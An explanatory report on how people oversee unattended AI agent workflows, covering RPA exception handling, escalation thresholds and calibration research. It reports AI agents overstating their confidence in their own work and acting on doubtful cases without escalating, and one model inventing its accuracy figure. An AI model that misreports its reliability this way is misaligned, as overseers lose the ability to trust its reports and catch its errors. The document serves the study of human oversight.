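# Human oversight and escalation in unattended AI agent workflows

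## What unattended workflows are and where people enter them

An unattended workflow is a multi-step process that software starts and runs without a person watching each step. Banks use them to open accounts, insurers to settle small claims, and accounts departments to match invoices against orders. Most cases go through without trouble. A person has to handle the rest because they need a decision that the software cannot make or that the firm does not want it to make. Human oversight of these workflows largely means deciding which cases reach a person, what information comes with them, and whether the person's answer affects the outcome.

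In an unattended workflow, the software runs without a person watching each step, though the firm may still have staff on the process. In attended operation, a person starts the software, sees each result and usually confirms it before the software acts on it. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) surveyed 22 systems and found this pattern in products labelled "copilot", most of which operate a host application while the user confirms each step. Workflows, by contrast, typically start on an event or a schedule and then run unattended. Some run unobserved except at checkpoints, where a person inspects an intermediate result, either on every run or only when a decision is critical or the system's confidence is low.

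Much of the vocabulary is older than AI agents. The Workflow Management Coalition, a standards body that software vendors founded in 1993, defined a workflow engine as the software that provides the run-time environment for a process. The engine moves a case through defined steps and assigns each step to a program or a person. Practitioners use the term straight-through processing when a case goes from start to finish without human involvement. An exception is a case or event that the automated path cannot complete or is not allowed to complete. For example, a firm can forbid its software to make certain payments even though the software is able to make them. Some exceptions are technical faults that a retry may fix, and others come from the case itself.

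The Workflow Management Coalition's *Terminology & Glossary* (1999) used "escalation" for any procedure that starts when a case fails a condition, and added that such procedures typically involve a higher level of authority. With AI agents, the word has the narrower meaning of passing a decision, with its context, from the automated process to a person with authority to make it. An alert to someone without that authority is not an escalation in this sense.

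### From workflow engines to agents

Workflow engines grew out of office paperwork. In the mid-1990s, Hollingsworth's *The Workflow Reference Model* traced them to several kinds of product, including image processing, document management and electronic mail. Once a firm had scanned a paper form, it had to get the image to the right desks in the right order. Hollingsworth found the technology most common in staff-intensive offices such as insurance and banking. Designers defined the process in advance, and the engine interpreted that definition at run time, sending work to people as ordinary participants in the process. In the same decade, the financial industry took an interest in straight-through processing, which spared employees from repeatedly entering the same information during a transaction. *Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers* (2020) treats straight-through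 processing as a preliminary form of later software robots.

Robotic process automation (RPA) refers to tools that operate the user interface of other systems as a person would (van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, 2018). For example, a robot follows a script to copy a figure from one screen and type it into another. *Robotic Process Automation* describes this as automation from the outside in, whereas the classical approach is to improve the information systems themselves.

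Robotic process automation appealed to firms because it offered speed at a low cost. In an interview for McKinsey's *The value of robotic process automation*, the researcher Leslie Willcocks described an insurer that had cut the time it took to process 500 premium advice notes from brokers from two days to 30 minutes. A person still had to put the brokers' data into a standard form, and the robot could not handle exceptions. An engineer reviewed these and wrote rules for them, until the robot could eventually do 90 or 95 per cent of the work. Willcocks reported first-year returns of between 30 and 200 per cent from 16 case studies, though firms whose projects failed were probably less likely to let researchers study them.

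A script covers only what its writer foresaw. *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on exception handling in agent workflows, points out that moving a button on the screen or renaming a form field is enough to make a robot fail. This makes robots expensive to maintain, but it can also help oversight, because a robot that cannot find its button generally stops, which can bring the case to a person's attention.

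An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and carries them out with tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Weber notes that some authors call any prompt-and-response component an agent, while others require tools, planning or some control over the flow of execution. If a field is renamed, an agent can work out which field is meant and carry on. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), a comparison of robotic process automation (RPA) and agents in healthcare, cites earlier research that found agents more adaptable to changing interfaces, and a warning that they may cost more to run on large-scale tasks.

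Unlike a script, which stops at a claim that fits none of its rules, an agent can improvise and carry on. Often the improvisation is what the firm wanted. When it is not, the workflow may continue without producing an error message or adding the claim to anyone's list.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance for testing, because designers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Willcocks's engineer could write a rule for each new exception because the exception had come to him. With an agent, either the agent has to recognise that it should ask, or something outside it has to catch the exception.

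In practice, firms mix the generations. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) distinguishes workflows where designers fix the order of steps and a model performs some of them from systems where the model chooses the order. Most of the enterprise deployments observed for the paper had a fixed order with some agentic steps, and the paper recommends the minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome. Weber finds the same mix in products on sale, since many established RPA and workflow platforms now offer blocks that call a language model to draft a reply or route a message.

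### Where people enter

A person can enter an unattended workflow in four places: before an action, on an escalated case, after the work is complete, and in the design of the process.

When a person must consent before an action, the workflow usually has an approval gate, where it stops until they do. The agent may have prepared a payment or a letter, but it has not sent it. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes an example from n8n, an open-source automation platform. A model improves a text that a user has submitted, and the workflow sends the result to a reviewer by Slack or email. If the reviewer approves the text, the workflow publishes it. If the reviewer rejects it, the workflow follows a separate path, and if the reviewer doesn't respond, it goes to a manager. This kind of gate applies to a type of action, regardless of how confident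 the agent is in a particular case.

A case is escalated to a person because of something specific to that case. For example, it may have broken a rule or exceeded a limit, or the agent's estimated probability of being right may have fallen below its escalation threshold, the level below which it should ask instead of act. The reviewer is supposed to make the decision rather than just approve one, but that distinction can become less clear when the agent sends a recommendation with the file.

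Reviewers check completed work in samples or batches, after the payment has gone out. This delays nothing and can reveal errors that the agent never suspected, but it comes too late for actions that nobody can reverse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. This objection is strong in claims work, where a file can look complete but rest on a misread policy, and a reviewer who sees only the closing letter would have no reason to question it.

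Repairing the process changes how later cases are handled. Without repair, reviewers keep deciding the same unusual case. Willcocks's engineer repaired the process when he wrote a new rule, and a manager does so by correcting an agent's instructions or removing its access to the payment system. The Workflow Management Coalition gave such work to an administrator, whose duties could include processing exceptions and controlling the versions of a process definition.

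*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead lists approval checkpoints, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, which the deployer should combine to suit the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. Monitoring and AI assistance are ways of noticing problems. Whoever notices one still has to refuse an action, decide a case, correct a result or change the process, so these are still the four places where people enter the workflow.

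In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) analyse an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model, the software harness around it, the environment in which it acts, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Credentials and approval gates belong to the harness, not the model, so the same model can recommend payments at one insurer and make them at another. Zhu and Cai also caution against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

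Designers seem to rarely include a human approval step, at least in the workflows they publish. Tang and colleagues analysed 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models, tracing the paths from each model to external actions such as sending a message. They detected a human approval step on such a path in 167 workflows (2.78 per cent). In 1,592 (26.52 per cent), the model's output could reach an external action with no person or checking logic in between. In another 2,509 (41.80 per cent), the output passed through logic such as a condition or a parser.

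These are templates, many of them perhaps tutorials or demonstrations, and a firm may add gates before putting one into production. The method required explicit signs of approval and did not count review after the event. However, it classified a whole workflow as human-gated if even one path had a gate. The figures describe design habits in one public library and do not measure the share of business processes that run without human approval.

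### Why firms remove people

Human oversight is often the main expense in running an agent. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which quotes model prices as of early July 2026, looks at an agent that performs a customer service task in banking. Human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 per cent of the agent's variable run costs, while tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge, often account for 20 to 25 per cent.

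The estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight's share of the total cost must be smaller than the estimate suggests. It also covers only one kind of task, and McKinsey notes that work such as generating code has significant token costs. The numbers come from the consultancy's own analysis and client work, so they are only an indication of scale.

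Still, a manager under pressure to save money will look at the largest variable cost. McKinsey Quarterly's *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that 93 per cent of respondents to one survey said they had exceeded their AI budgets, and one-fifth of respondents to another said their organisations had limited AI use because of its operating costs.

McKinsey advises firms to redesign workflows so that fewer exceptions arise and reviews become simpler. A firm can follow this advice by removing the causes of exceptions, with clearer forms or better data, or by letting the agent ask less often. The two look alike on a cost report, but only removing the causes improves decisions.

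Nor does the saving depend on removing everybody. In McKinsey's illustration of a customer opening a bank account, the cost falls from about $50 to $150 per customer to about $10 to $30, with two to four teams of people still overseeing five to seven agents. McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of agent runs in this kind of work. (Whether onboarding suits agents at all is less clear than the illustration implies. McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* lists investor onboarding among the predictable, tightly governed workflows where agents could add more complexity and uncertainty than value.)

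Firms also have reasons besides cost to remove human approval. The Singapore Consensus notes that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them, and it would let firms relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. That is a reasonable basis for removing an approval step, provided that someone has measured the reliability. Some firms removed people before measuring it and later had to return work to staff.

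### An invented insurer

An imaginary insurer handles 10,000 small claims a month with an AI agent. A review by a person takes 15 minutes and costs $20. A wrong decision costs $200 on average, whether it is a payment that the policy does not cover or a refusal that the insurer later has to reverse. Two reviewers, each working 160 hours a month, can do 1,280 reviews if they do nothing else.

| Share of claims under review | Reviews a month | Hours | Cost |
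|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 250 | $20,000 |
| 12.8% (both reviewers fully occupied) | 1,280 | 320 | $25,600 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 500 | $40,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 2,500 | $200,000 |

The two reviewers could cover the lower end of McKinsey's 10 to 20 per cent but not the upper end, and reviewing every claim would take nearly 16 people. If the insurer's variable costs split in the same proportions as those of McKinsey's banking agent, and both reviewers are fully occupied, the other variable costs would be roughly $8,500 to $11,000 a month. That is about $1 a claim, compared with $20 for each claim that a person reviews.

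A routine claim does not involve that $20. A policyholder asks for $180 for a cracked phone screen and uploads a photograph and a repair receipt. When the form arrives, the workflow engine opens a case and hands it to the agent. The agent reads the receipt, looks up the policy, finds that it covers accidental damage and was in force on the day, and proposes payment. A fixed rule in the engine confirms that the sum is below the limit, the payment system sends the money, and the agent writes the letter. This is called straight-through processing, and a person will see the claim only if it is later included in a sample of completed work.

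The disputed $600 claim is for a floor that a leak ruined. The policyholder writes that a pipe burst, but her plumber's invoice mentions corrosion over several months, and the policy excludes gradual damage unless the leak was hidden. A scripted robot would probably have sent the file to a person simply because it couldn't interpret the invoice's free text. The agent can read the invoice, so it could also decide the claim itself, either by accepting the policyholder's account or by refusing her because of one phrase.

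This insurer has instructed the agent to escalate when documents conflict. The engine pauses the case and adds it to a reviewer's list with the claim, the invoice, the policy clause and a short summary of the conflict. The reviewer phones the plumber, learns that the corroded pipe ran inside a wall, and decides to pay. Because the payment is over $500, it then waits at an approval gate for a supervisor's consent. Some weeks later, a manager notices that reviewers have made the same phone call on eleven other claims, and adds a question to the claim form about where the pipe was.

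## How workflow engines and software robots handle exceptions

Workflow engines and software robots handle exceptions by following rules that a developer wrote in advance. The developer decides which events count as exceptions, whether the software retries, and when it passes the case to a person. This works well for events that the developer foresaw and the software can detect.

### One item in a queue

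An RPA system usually keeps its pending work in a queue. UiPath's *About Queues and Transactions* describes queues in which each item holds the data for one piece of work, such as an invoice or a customer's details. Robots first take items with deadlines, ordered by priority and then by deadline. They then take the rest by priority, with the oldest first when priorities are equal.

In UiPath's system, an item begins with the status "new", which changes to "in progress" when a robot takes it. The robot then marks the item as successful or failed. If an item stays in progress for about 24 hours, the system labels it abandoned. A failed item also has an exception type, which usually depends on how the developer wrote the automation. By default, the system retries failures of some types but not others.

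UiPath explains the difference with the example of a robot that copies employees' phone numbers from a database into a financial application. If the application freezes, the robot cannot find the field for the number, and the item fails. This is a system exception (UiPath calls it an application exception), a technical failure that a retry may fix because the application may be working again by then.

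If the application works but one of the phone numbers is missing a digit, the field rejects the number. This is a business exception, because the data breaks a rule. Retrying would not supply the missing digit, so UiPath suggests steps such as notifying a person.

Customers who want automatic retries have to switch them on. According to UiPath's *Managing Queues in Orchestrator*, they can set the maximum number of retries from 1 to 50, and each retry links to the original item so that staff can trace all the attempts. ServiceNow's *Using auto-retry functionality for your failed work items in RPA Hub* describes the same rule for RPA Hub, which retries application exceptions up to a maximum number of attempts but does not automatically retry business exceptions.

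A developer who chooses the wrong exception type can create unnecessary work for reviewers or delay a claim. Suppose the imaginary insurer's document store goes down for ten minutes, and 200 claims fail as business exceptions. Reviewers would have 50 hours of work, costing $4,000, that a retry would probably have avoided. If the developer makes the opposite mistake, the robot repeats a hopeless attempt until it reaches the retry limit, and the policyholder waits longer for a person to look at her claim.

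Retries can also do damage. If an application freezes after sending a payment but before confirming it, the robot may record a failure and pay again on the second attempt. UiPath lets customers require a unique reference for each queue item, which stops a process from adding the same invoice to the queue twice. But retried items are exempt from that check, so the developer still has to make the robot look for an earlier payment before it sends another.

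When retrying makes no sense or has not worked, staff can assign the item to a reviewer, who finds it on a page of review requests. The reviewer can mark it for another attempt, which creates a new item, or mark it as verified, which blocks further retries. According to UiPath, the "verified" mark has no other effect in the system. Somebody still has to find the missing digit and get the correct number into the financial application, so a manager who counts verified items may not learn how many have been fixed.

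### What workflow engines add

A workflow engine has to handle more than the step that failed, because other people or programs may already be working on the same case. *Workflow Exception Patterns* (Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, 2006) groups the exceptions that an engine can detect into five types and illustrates each with a firm that takes an order, checks the customer's credit, picks the goods from a warehouse and ships them.

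| Exception type | Event in the order process | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Work item failure | The credit check fails | Below $100 of credit, start the next step; from $100 upwards, run the check again |
| Deadline expiry | Nobody has finished picking the goods in time | Reassign the picking to someone else, and give the customer a small credit if the goods cannot leave within 48 hours |
| Resource unavailability | Data or a worker is unavailable | Restart the step, with a different worker if necessary |
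| External trigger | News arrives of a freeze on the customer's account | Stop all work on the order and undo everything since it began |
| Constraint violation | The order exceeds the customer's remaining credit | Stop all the associated work |

For each type of exception, the designer decides what happens to the step itself, what happens to the rest of the case, and whether to repair any effects. Russell and colleagues list 15 ways to treat the step, which depend on whether a worker has already accepted or started it. With three options for the rest of the case and three for the repair, there are 135 combinations, though many make no sense for a given type of exception. One combination, for example, stops a step that has already started, lets the rest of the case continue, and runs a repair step.

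A firm can attach such a response to a single task, a whole process or every process it runs, and the most specific one applies. It can also make the response depend on conditions, such as using one for sums below $1,000 and another for sums above that.

Some of these responses remove a check. In the order process, a failed credit check on a small sum does not hold up the order, so the firm has in effect agreed to give small amounts of credit without checking. An engine can also mark a step as complete when its deadline expires, which starts the later steps. If that step was a human review, the case goes ahead unreviewed, with the same status as if the reviewer had approved it.

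Russell and colleagues also assessed eight workflow products and process languages. Only deadlines had widespread support, and none of the eight could handle an unavailable worker or data source. The assessment is twenty years old, so it doesn't show what firms can buy now. Among current products, UiPath lets a customer set a deadline for items in a queue, such as two hours after arrival. It notifies a user when items are at risk of missing their deadlines, but this doesn't ensure that anyone acts.

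A deadline can also change how carefully people look at a case. *Deadline-based Escalation in Process-Aware Information Systems* (van der Aalst, Rosemann and Dumas) uses "escalation" for any planned change in how a process runs when it is in danger of missing a deadline. This is broader than passing a decision to someone with authority, and can even mean letting less qualified people do the work.

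One example is an Australian insurer with two call centres, each of which takes around 9,000 calls a week normally and more than 20,000 during the storm season. Managers rate the severity of the storms on a four-level scale and bring in casual workers and staff from other departments. Call handlers also collect less information from each claimant, which reduces the average call from 550 seconds to 380 for experienced staff and 450 for the newcomers. The newcomers take new and simple claims, while experienced staff handle complicated follow-up calls.

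In the paper's model, a claim that has been open for more than an hour also gets a quick assessment, which takes 400 seconds instead of 660. This keeps claims moving, but a claim may have waited because it was difficult, and it then gets about 40 per cent less of an assessor's time. If the insurer measures only lateness, the quick assessment will look like a success even if it produces more wrong decisions.

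### Undoing completed steps

When a step fails, earlier steps may already have taken effect. A database can often undo them by rolling back, which cancels every change made since the work began. This is harder when the work takes days, because the database would have to lock the records involved until the end.

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a way to keep long database transactions from delaying short ones. A long transaction is split into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Each takes effect as soon as it finishes, and other work can run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence succeeds or compensating transactions "amend a partial execution". A compensating transaction undoes a completed step as far as possible.

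In the disputed $600 claim for the floor, the workflow might set $600 aside in the insurer's accounts, pay the policyholder and send her a letter before the next step fails because her policy had lapsed. The engine can then compensate for these steps in reverse order by sending a correction, asking for the money back and releasing the $600 in the accounts. The accounts will be right again once she repays, but she has already read the first letter and may have spent the money on a new floor. The insurer might also prefer a person to decide whether to ask for the money back.

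In the order example, the firm's small credit for a late delivery also makes up for the delay without undoing it. Designers can reduce the need for compensation by checking the policy before the payment and, more generally, by leaving the steps that are hardest to reverse until last. They also have to write a compensating step for each action that might need one, and the engine will run that step only if something signals that the case has gone wrong.

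### Poppy at Xchanging

*Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) is a study of Xchanging, which did back-office processing for Lloyd's of London and the wider London insurance market. Xchanging used software from the RPA vendor Blue Prism, which also sponsored the research. The researchers interviewed staff at both companies, and much of the evidence comes from people who ran or supplied the project, so the results are best read as a favourable account of a project that went well.

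One of the robots handled London premium advice notes, which brokers use to submit insurance premiums for processing. Staff used to open a broker's unstructured data file, check it, look up more data in another system, create the note and upload it to a central repository with its supporting documents. The volume was high, and the staff did not much like the work. One staff member named the robot Poppy because the idea for it came on Remembrance Day.

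After the change, brokers submitted their premiums as before. A person put the data into a standard template and passed it to Poppy. The robot ran the checks that staff used to do, then either completed the note or rejected it as an exception. People checked the rejects.

By May 2015, Poppy completed 93 per cent of notes at the first attempt. Xchanging's automated processes as a whole had the same success rate, compared with an original target of 80 per cent. Paul Donaldson, who led the project, said the company left about 7 per cent to people, "mainly business exceptions, or things process users don't want us to do". System exceptions were very rare, and usually came from an application that was down or behaved unexpectedly.

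Donaldson put the volume at about 70,000 cases a month. If the 7 per cent applies to those cases, people still had to deal with about 4,900 of them, compared with 14,000 if the robots had only met their target. At the imaginary insurer's 15 minutes per review, 4,900 cases would take 1,225 hours, or the full working time of nearly eight people. (The volume itself is uncertain. A summary table in the study gives 120,000 cases a month, followed by two question marks.)

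The 7 per cent figure covers exceptions, so it probably leaves out the people who filled in Poppy's templates. The completion rate doesn't measure accuracy either, since a robot can complete a note that contains a wrong premium. The study's speed figures are also inconsistent. According to the main text, Poppy could process 500 notes in around 30 minutes, as Willcocks also told McKinsey. But according to a footnote, it took five minutes to process 25 notes, and at that rate 500 would take 100 minutes. Even the slower rate is a large improvement, because a person used to take two hours and five minutes to process those 25 notes.

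The same company also processed electronic policies, or e-policies, which had once occupied 20 full-time staff. The business was in decline, and the process had unnecessary steps. The team removed them and automated what it could, using the same method as for Poppy. This reduced the staff from seven to two. Those two remained because most e-policies were business exceptions, and far fewer cases fitted the rules than with Poppy.

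Xchanging also looked for standardised, high-volume work and rejected several processes before choosing its first four. The 93 per cent figure therefore comes from work that the company chose because it suited robots, and a firm that automates less regular work should expect to keep more people.

### How exceptions become rules

Xchanging reached its 93 per cent after the launch, through what Donaldson described as continuous improvement. Donaldson said that some problems appeared only in live operation, however much the team had tested. Willcocks's engineer did similar work by writing a rule for each new kind of exception.

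Staff have to record why each case failed, group the failures by cause, and decide whether to change the robot or the data that reaches it. Russell and colleagues mention research that searched workflow logs for past exceptions to find suitable responses. Knowledge of how to handle exceptions can also come from the people who used to do the job. At Xchanging, another robot closed insurance claims that had been inactive for two years. Ann Manning, who worked on that process, told the researchers that all 400 decisions programmed into the robot came from her own brain.

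Whether a rule is worth writing depends mostly on how often it would apply. Suppose the imaginary insurer uses a scripted robot, and 300 claims a month go to reviewers because the receipt is in a foreign currency. A rule that converts the amount would eliminate those reviews and save $6,000 a month. A rule that applied only twice a month would save $40, and testing it could easily cost more. Firms therefore tend to automate the common exceptions and leave people with the rare ones, which may well take longer than 15 minutes each.

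The people who review exceptions also need to maintain their knowledge of ordinary cases. When Xchanging automated the closing of old claims, the adjusters who had handled them moved to other roles, some of them on the automation project. If the market changes its rules for closing claims, some of the robot's 400 decisions will be out of date, and the robot will keep applying them until somebody notices.

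A faulty rule is harder to catch than a missing one. Without a currency rule, the insurer's robot sends each foreign receipt to a person. If an engineer adds a rule that uses the exchange rate on the day of the claim, but the policy specifies the day of purchase, the robot will pay the wrong amount on most of the 300 claims and send none of them to a reviewer.

### Wrong values that look right

All of these methods depend on the software detecting the exception, so they miss a wrong value in a valid format, which raises no exception. Russell and colleagues' framework explicitly assumes that an engine can detect an exception and its type immediately, and designers can write responses only for the types they expect.

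In UiPath's example, the financial application rejects the phone number because it is a digit short. If the clerk had swapped two digits instead, the application would have accepted the number because its length was right, and the robot would have marked the item as successful. Nobody would have noticed the mistake until someone called the number.

More validation helps up to a point. UiPath lets customers define a format for the data in a queue, which can require certain fields, limit a number to a range, or set the length or pattern of a text. An item that does not conform fails with a business exception. With these checks, the imaginary insurer could reject a claim that has no policy number or a negative amount. The checks would not stop a $180 phone repair entered as $280, because $280 is also a reasonable price for a repair and is below the limit for payment.

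To catch that error, the software needs something to compare the figure with. The constraint in the order example compares the value of the order with the customer's credit limit and current balance. The insurer could likewise compare the amount on the claim form with the total on the receipt. This would expose a typing error on the form, but not an inflated receipt or a misreading that put the same wrong figure in both places. To catch those, the insurer depends on a person who checks a sample of completed claims or on a complaint from the policyholder, and few policyholders will complain about receiving $100 too much.

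The problem is worse when an AI agent reads the documents, because it may continue where a script would have stopped. It can misread an unfamiliar document and still fill every field with a plausible value of the correct type, which no format check will reject.

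## How an AI agent decides whether to act or ask

An AI agent can make a mistake without raising an exception, so a firm needs a way other than exceptions to decide which cases reach a person. It can send a case to a person when the agent's estimated probability of being right is below a threshold, or it can name actions that need a person however confident the agent is.

### The threshold

Suppose the agent has reached a decision that is right with probability p. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. If it asks, the firm pays for a review. Assume for the moment that the reviewer always decides correctly. Asking is then cheaper when the review costs less than (1 − p) times the cost of an error, which is the same as:

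p < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost)

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. At the imaginary insurer, a review costs $20 and an error costs $200, so the threshold is 1 − 20/200 = 0.90.

For a routine claim such as the cracked phone screen, p might be 0.97. The expected cost of acting is then 0.03 × $200 = $6, which is less than $20, so the agent should pay without asking. For a claim with p = 0.80, the expected cost is $40, so the agent should ask.

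A third claim has a true p of 0.82, but the agent estimates it at 0.92. The agent therefore expects acting to cost $16, less than the $20 review, and pays the claim. The true expected cost is 0.18 × $200 = $36, which is $16 more than a review. A manager who looked at this claim alone would probably see nothing wrong, because the decision has an 82 per cent chance of being right and the loss shows up only over many such claims.

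The rule is much older than AI agents. It is a form of the reject option, usually credited to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, which lets a machine leave a doubtful item unclassified when doing so would do less harm than a mistake. Later work on "learning to defer" sends that item to an expert. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes the system as simultaneously learning to make predictions and to decide when to defer.

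*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the rule to language models. It proves that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost if the agent's estimates are accurate. It also shows that overestimating its accuracy by a fixed amount makes an agent behave as if the threshold were lower by that amount.

If the insurer's agent always overestimates by 0.10, its effective threshold is 0.80 instead of 0.90. If 600 claims a month are spread evenly between those values, the agent acts on all of them and the insurer loses an average of $10 on each, or $6,000 a month. If the agent underestimates by 0.10, its effective threshold is 1.00, and it sends almost every claim to a reviewer.

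### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent assigns a confidence of 0.92 to its decisions on 100 claims, about 92 of those decisions should be correct. The insurer can check this only by having people review a sample of claims, including ones the agent acted on.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models review agents' finished work on 100 difficult coding tasks and estimate the chance that it was correct. Each model reviewed work by agents built on that same model.

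| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction of the original estimates worked even better, almost eliminating the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

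Such a correction is easy to make, but it doesn't make the estimates any better at separating successful tasks from failed ones. Given one of each, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates ranked the successful task higher about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Once corrected, estimates like these are all close to the average success rate. If the insurer's agent were right on 93 per cent of claims and its estimates separated right from wrong decisions no better than these, almost every estimate would be about 0.93 and the agent would never ask, whereas at an average of 85 per cent it would always ask.

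Confidence estimates made before the work began distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking result can anchor the reviewing model. Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58 to 17 per cent between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, with a slightly larger drop on tasks that succeeded. A rule that escalated whenever confidence dropped would have sent successful work to people as readily as failed work.

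The models usually failed at these tasks, so the size of the gap may be different for routine claims. The same method of checking works for those claims too, and it requires only records of the agent's estimates and the eventual outcomes.

A firm can also use those records to estimate confidence from how the agent worked. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple model on features of an agent's whole sequence of steps, and report better calibration than existing methods on eight benchmarks. At the insurer, such features might include how often the agent reopened the policy or changed its proposed decision. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent reports uncertainty scores between 0 and 1 with each action. A workflow engine could apply the threshold to scores like these, instead of leaving the choice to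 the agent.

### How models choose by default

Firms often just tell an agent to ask when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models and found that the agent's response to this instruction depends heavily on the model.

The models used four large sets of real records to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether crowd-workers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user had rated more highly. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas involving a self-driving car, served as a robustness check.

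Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model was given a case, told how accurate a simple rule was for similar cases, and asked for a prediction. For example, it might be told that lenders had approved 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. By varying the stated accuracy, the researchers could measure how the choice changed with p without relying on the model's own estimate of p.

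Researchers ran 250 cases per condition and fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates. They used the line to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
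| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

According to the fitted line, a model with a value over 100 per cent would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. This is an extrapolation, and some models' escalation rates moved up and down instead of falling steadily, so the exact values matter less than the spread.

The researchers did not tell the models about costs in these runs, so no threshold in the table is wrong in itself. But a firm that switched models without changing its instructions could get a very different workflow. At the insurer, GPT-5-mini would tend to act on a claim with p = 0.70, at an expected cost of $60, while Llama 3.3 70B would send most claims to the two reviewers. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini had a much lower threshold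 than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

The researchers then removed the statement of accuracy. They inferred how accurate each model took itself to be from how often it now escalated, and compared this with its real accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 per cent. Average self-estimates ranged from 76 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 97 per cent for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual averages were between 75 and 80 per cent. (The inference assumes that removing the statement changed nothing except the model's estimate of p, which may not be quite true.)

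An average can also hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments, yet its average self-estimate of 80 per cent was close to its actual accuracy of 78 per cent. An insurer that checked its agent only across all claims could similarly miss that the agent was sending too many phone claims to review and too few water claims.

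Mixtral 8x7B rated itself far too highly but still escalated most of the time, so overconfidence did not necessarily go with a low threshold for acting. On the moral dilemmas, every model tested escalated at least 68 per cent of cases, with or without the statement of accuracy, perhaps because such questions have no agreed answer.

### Telling the model what errors cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, which makes the best threshold 75 per cent. They also gave the models more room to reason before answering. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

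| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither stating the costs nor adding more reasoning helped much alone. With more reasoning, the model predicted more accurately but escalated less, so it acted on too many doubtful cases. Both models did best with the costs and more reasoning together. A firm should therefore tell the agent the firm's actual costs, which many instructions leave out. Even then, GPT-5-mini made the more expensive choice in about one case in eight.

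Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, appeared to solve the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the steps of working out the error rate from the stated accuracy, multiplying it by the cost ratio, and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. They used three of the datasets and cost ratios from 2 to 50 for training, then tested the model on four datasets with three wordings of the costs. It scored 100 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations and 98.3 per cent in the other. It scored 100 per cent on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

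That result depended on telling the model how accurate it was. When the researchers left this out, the score fell to about 84 per cent on the two datasets they tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. The average stayed that high because a wrong figure seldom changes the decision at extreme cost ratios. At a ratio of 4, the score was only 48 to 68 per cent.

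Training taught the model to apply the threshold, but a single line of code in a workflow engine can do that without error once p is known. Finding p is the difficult part, and the insurer has nobody to supply it for each claim.

The insurer could build something similar from its own records. If reviewers check 200 water claims and find that the agent decided 164 correctly, the agent's accuracy on water claims is about 0.82. The engine can use that figure in place of the agent's 0.92 and send such claims to a person. This treats all water claims alike, so the insurer would want to split them where it has enough reviewed cases, for example by whether the documents agree.

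None of the eight models was among the strongest available in 2026, and the tasks were yes-or-no predictions from a short description. The particular thresholds will soon be out of date. Anyone relying on a model will probably still need to measure its threshold first, since neither model size nor family predicted it.

### Asking for a missing fact

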